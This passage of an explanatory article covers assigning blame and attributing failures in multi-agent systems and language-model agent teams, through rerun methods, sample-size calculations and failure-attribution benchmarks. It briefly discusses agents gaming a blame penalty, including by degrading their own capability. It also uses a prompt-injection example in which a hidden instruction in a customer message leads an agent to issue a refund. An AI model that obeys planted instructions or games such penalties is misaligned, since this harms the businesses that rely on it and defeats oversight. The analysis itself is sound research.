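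This does not mean the clinician deserves 73.5% of the blame. The clinician was following the AI's advice, and the AI had learned from a simulator in which vasopressors worked less well than they should. The AI's 26.5% covers only its later recommendations, not its advice at step 10. The estimated 82% chance of success also depends on luck inferred from the whole episode, including events after the decision. To judge the clinician fairly, we would need the chances of success given what was known at step 10, and whether the clinician had reason to distrust the AI.

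Blame may depend on more than foreseeable consequences. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a collision in which one driver ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash. The other was driving below the speed limit and could probably have avoided it by speeding. Under a rule based only on outcomes, the driver who obeyed the law is to blame. Most people would blame the one who ignored the sign, because they judge conduct by duties as well as results. Intentions may matter too. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of how much control an agent had over an outcome and how far it acted to bring that outcome about.

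### Can agents game their blame?

If blame affects the agents' rewards, they have a reason to reduce it, and preventing the outcome may not be the cheapest way. Mu and Najib consider agents that maximise

reward − λ × blame

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Their worked equilibrium for the junction uses crash probabilities that contradict the ones above, but we can do a simpler calculation from the table of blame.

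Suppose that driving on saves each car time worth 1 point, that λ is 5, and that there is no other penalty for a crash. Car 1's blame penalty for driving on would be at least 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 points, so it brakes. Car 2's penalty is then only 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points, so it drives on. The probability of a crash is 0.2, compared with 0.12 if both had braked. Car 2 would brake as well only if λ were above 12.5. Its blame is small because its brakes are poor, so the penalty influences the more dangerous car less.

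A car can also reduce its blame by becoming less capable. If car 1's owner let its brakes wear until they failed as often as car 2's, its blame when neither car brakes would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. Car 2's blame would rise from 0.24 to 0.32 even though its behaviour had not changed, and the share assigned to no one would triple to 0.36. The worn brakes would count as bad luck under this rule. To prevent this, the model must include maintenance among car 1's earlier actions. Doing its best would then mean maintaining the brakes as well as using them, and car 1's blame would return to 0.64.

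## What can be learned by rerunning the agents with fresh randomness?

Dividing the blame for a particular day requires working out how that day's chance events would have turned out under other choices. Investigators without a causal model or a simulator they can reset may still be able to run the agents again. They can change one thing, run the episode many times, and compare the results with those from unchanged runs.

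This measures an average effect from a given point in the episode:

E[ Y | state at step t, new action ] − E[ Y | state at step t, recorded action ]

Every rerun starts from the state at step t, which already includes the effects of earlier randomness, but the randomness from step t onwards is new. We therefore can't learn from reruns what the new action would have led to under the same randomness as in the recorded episode.

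In the gridworld, rerunning the episode from step 3 with each object would give green's average effect of −9.2 points, not its counterfactual effect of +19.55 points.

Comparing the green reruns with the recorded score would also be a mistake. The difference would be the +40.80 we found earlier by redrawing every penalty, which includes the team's 50 points of bad luck. People usually investigate bad results, which tend to involve bad luck, so this comparison makes almost any change look like an improvement. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of failures by language-model agents, compares each changed action with a placebo, which is a rerun of the original action, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

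### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose we want to detect an effect of 10 points, and random penalties give the return a standard deviation of 40. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 40² / n). By the usual convention, we accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The effect must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

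n = 2 × 40² × 2.8² / 10² ≈ 251

We need 251 runs of each version, or 502 in total. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

We need fewer runs if both versions use the same random draws. If the returns within a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference falls by a factor of 1 − ρ, and so does the number of runs:

| Correlation within a pair | Pairs needed | Total runs |
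|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate draws) | 251 | 502 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 252 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 52 |

In the gridworld, detecting the 9.2-point difference between pink and green would take about 79 runs with each object. If each actor had the same random draws at each time step in both versions, the correlation between the two versions' results would be about 0.84, and 15 pairs of runs would be enough. The result would still be an average effect, because each pair would use new draws instead of those from the recorded episode.

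Sharing draws requires control over the random numbers, as in the FLARE wildfire simulator. This control is harder to get with a team of language models, because an investigator may be able to fix the environment's draws but not the models'. The correlation is then lower.

If the team is equally likely to complete a task or fail it, the standard deviation of the outcome is about 50 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point change in the success rate then takes 392 runs of each version. Developers often use far fewer. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a debugging method called DoVer accepts a repair if it works in two of three replays. If the team would succeed 30% of the time without a repair, a useless repair would pass this test 22% of the time.

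### Randomising actions to find the important agents

The owner of a team may want to know which agents matter most, without asking about a particular action. One could replace each agent's action with a random one at each moment and see how much the return changes, but a large team has too many combinations to test. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMAI, a method that trains a second set of agents to measure each agent's importance efficiently.

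Each original agent gets a masking agent that sees the same observations. At every step, the masking agent either keeps the original action or replaces it with a random one. It earns a small reward for each replacement, but training penalises any change in the team's average return, which the researchers first measure over 500 normal episodes. The masking agents therefore learn to randomise actions that make little difference to the return. An agent counts as important in a situation if its masking agent rarely replaces its actions there.

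To test the rankings, Chen and colleagues randomised the top-ranked agent's action at every step. They divided the resulting change in return by the change from doing the same to a randomly chosen agent, so a useful ranking scores above 1. The seven tasks were three battles in the computer game StarCraft, two football scenarios and two navigation problems. EMAI scored higher than three other methods in all seven, by 11% to 118%. In the largest battle, with 27 units on the team, the other methods scored close to 1 or below it.

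This test favours EMAI because it uses the same kind of randomisation as EMAI's training. Two other tests are more informative. The first added noise to what the top-ranked agent saw. The 27-unit team lost 1.41 points on average when EMAI chose the agent, and at most 0.48 when another method did. The second tried to improve the teams by giving the top-ranked agent actions from successful episodes in similar situations. In one football task, this gained 1.44 points with EMAI's ranking and at most 0.07 with the others. In a survey of 36 people who watched replays, 75% found EMAI's choices closer to their intuition and 58% thought they helped identify flaws in the strategy.

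Importance in this sense differs from credit or blame. A robot driving along the edge of a cliff is important because a random turn would be disastrous, even if it should have taken another road. Like difference rewards, the measure has trouble with redundant agents. If either of two fire crews would be enough, the masking agents can randomise one as long as they leave the other alone, so the ranking may arbitrarily place one crew far above the other. Because a masking agent only reacts to what its agent sees, the ranking describes typical play, not the luck of one episode.

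*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) trains the masks together with the agents. The agents share lists of the states where they have already tried random actions, so they can concentrate on other states. In a football task with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, randomising the actions at the moments MAGIC-MASK selected lowered the return by 3.25 points, compared with 2.00 for EMAI.

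The evidence for this method is weak. Maliha and Hougen first treat a larger drop as a sign of a better explanation, then praise their method for having the smallest drop, although their table shows it has the largest. Each agent gathers data in its own copy of the environment, so it is unclear how much of the interaction between teammates the method captures. On one measure of how much the masks change behaviour, each of the four comparison methods has exactly the same score in four very different games, which would be surprising if the scores had been measured separately.

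### Sampling futures to explain a decision

Reruns can also help explain why an agent made a decision. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called CEMA and tests it on self-driving cars. In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down. The self-driving car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why.

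CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 possible futures, using a model that predicts where the other cars might go. In some of these futures the car changes lanes, and in others it doesn't. CEMA then produces two kinds of explanation:

- For the purpose of the decision, it compares the average journey time, comfort and safety in futures with and without the lane change. The largest difference was in journey time, so the answer is that changing lanes gets the passenger there sooner.
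- For the circumstances that led to the decision, it trains a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict the lane change from what the cars do. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. Here, they were that the other car was slower and was braking.

In all four driving scenarios, CEMA's explanations agreed with those written by experts. It still found the main causes when the number of cars in the first scenario was increased to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from. Its ranking of causes also changed little with smaller samples or less accurate predictions of the other cars' behaviour.

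Gyevnar and colleagues also tested the explanations on human readers. They asked 54 people to explain the cars' behaviour in their own words, then had 200 others rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best of the human ones. When CEMA's explanations were not marked, readers rated them 0.22 points higher than the human ones on a five-point scale. When CEMA's were in bold, the difference was not significant. Readers who had seen the explanations also trusted self-driving cars slightly more, by 0.11 points. These results show that people found the explanations clear and convincing, but not that the explanations were correct.

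CEMA relies on correlations across the simulated futures, and the car decides in which of them it changes lanes. If it tends to change lanes when traffic is slow, comparing journey times mixes the effect of the lane change with the effect of the traffic. Forcing the car to change lanes in a random half of the futures would separate the two. CEMA is also meant to find what caused a decision, while the other methods are meant to find how a decision affected a shared result.

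### Finding the step where a language model went wrong

Suppose a language-model customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund happens at the third step, but the mistake was the decision at the second. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a method published in June, locates such mistakes by resampling one step at a time.

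For each step, the program keeps everything before it as recorded and samples a new choice from the same model. It then continues the run to the end, and repeats this many times. The step's effect is the difference between the failure rate of these reruns and the recorded outcome, with a confidence interval. The method can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or replace the model from that step on. If the agents in a team take turns, each turn can be a step.

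Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Suppose a run has three steps, and it fails only if the second goes wrong, which happens 30% of the time. The recorded run failed. The reruns then give:

| Step redrawn | Failure rate in reruns | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant) | 30% | −70 points |
| 2 (the mistake) | 30% | −70 points |
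| 3 (irrelevant) | 100% | 0 |

Step 1 looks as important as step 2 because redrawing it gives the agent another chance at step 2. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which he calls the point of commitment. After that step, choosing again no longer saves the run. In this example, the rule correctly picks step 2.

But the answer can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose redrawing a late step would save the run 5% of the time, perhaps because a checker occasionally notices the error. With 20 reruns, the program would usually find no significant effect and pick an earlier step, but with 500 it would detect the effect and pick the late step, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

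The rule also picks only one step when a failure needs two mistakes. For such cases, the program estimates Shapley values by holding different groups of steps as recorded and redrawing the rest. Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if its first two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 0.3. If both are redrawn, the failure rate is 0.09. Holding one recorded mistake in place raises it to 0.3, and holding both raises it to 1. Each mistake's share is therefore

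½ (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and close to zero for an irrelevant third step. In a second artificial run with a single planted mistake, the point-of-commitment rule found the right step.

These tests show that the program calculates what it is meant to, but not how well it works on real agents, whose mistakes are less clear-cut. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, since an agent that really issued refunds would issue another in each rerun. He notes that isolating the direct effect of a step would require common random numbers, which are hard to arrange once two conversations have diverged.

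### Can a model find the mistake by reading the log?

Because reruns are expensive, many developers give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. The best-known test of this is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failures by teams of language models. Human experts chose the correct answer for each failure, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned it into a success. Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14%, but this figure is out of date.

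In October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) tested 12 models by asking them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the short logs, which average 9 steps, with 52.4%. Opus 4.8 scored highest on the long logs, which average 29 steps, with 39.3%. These scores are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so the second score would mean 11 correct answers. Naming the right agent is easier, and the best model did so for 82% of the long logs.

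More elaborate methods first reconstruct how information passed between the agents. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 52.0% of the short logs and 29.3% of the long ones. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) improved on the best earlier results in that paper's comparison by 4.4 points on the short logs and 3.45 on the long ones. In its last step, which the paper calls counterfactual verification, a language model judges whether a repair would have worked, without rerunning the agents.

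Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activity contains information about more mistakes than its answers identify. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models to pick out the faulty step. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it may partly have learned which kinds of step the experts tend to blame.

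The labels are open to dispute. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), experts labelled 220 failures independently before settling the uncertain cases together. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study also assigns the fault to a checker that misses an error it should have caught, while Who&When would assign it to the agent that made the error if correcting it would have saved the run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for several expert views of the same failure.

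The 220 failures also come with working copies of the agents, so reading the logs can be compared directly with rerunning the agents. A program that read the full logs found the right step 30.3% of the time. When it could also rerun the agents to test candidate steps, the figure rose to 33.3%. Complete logs made a bigger difference, because without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the program's accuracy was only 17%. But the reruns could have found a real cause that the experts had not labelled, and the score would count that as an error.

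Reruns can also provide better labels. According to *ReplayRCA*, Naagarajan and Streif found that always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test collections, but little better than chance on failures whose cause a rerun had confirmed. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the need for expert judgement by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, which produced 12,326 failures with a known source. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to recognise than the ones agents make on their own.

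### Asking for an executed counterfactual

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) proposed a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim should restore the agent to a point in the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. For example, one can correct an earlier error, insert one, present the same text as coming from somebody else, or replace the history with neutral text of the same length.

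They give an example of how logs can mislead. In a set of attacks on language-model agents, 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed malicious text in an online service's response, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way to begin with. The first figure alone therefore doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found no clear difference between this way of delivering the attack and others (odds ratio 1.15, 95% interval 0.63 to 2.02).

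Under the proposal, authors would report:

- the results of the altered continuations for each failure they explain, with repetitions unless the replay is exact. They could instead use a cheaper method of attribution, if they have tested it on representative cases confirmed by intervention and report its uncertainty;
- a replay certificate, which is a measurement of how closely a restored run with an unchanged history matches the original. A claim about one particular run needs an exact match, while a claim about averages needs the results to agree within a margin set in advance;
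- a check that their test would have noticed a faulty restoration.

A measurement by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows why the certificate matters. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, restored each state five times, and continued with a fixed program instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

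The same fault can spoil an estimate of an average effect. If five reruns start from the same random seed and nothing else varies, they are identical, and averaging them adds no information. The final result would not have revealed the problem here, because the program retried each failed tool and always got the same grade.

Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model the same request with the same seed, none of four repeated calls gave the same answer, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. Investigators who use hosted models may therefore have to estimate average effects instead, which requires many reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment, not yet run, that would use 288 restored states with three runs of each version. They calculate that it could detect differences in the success rate of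 about 8 to 10 percentage points.

An investigator can restore a run exactly and still measure the wrong effect. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later fails. If the investigator removes the mistake from the conversation but leaves the file missing, the agent continues in a situation that could not have arisen. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to restore the run to a point before the deletion.
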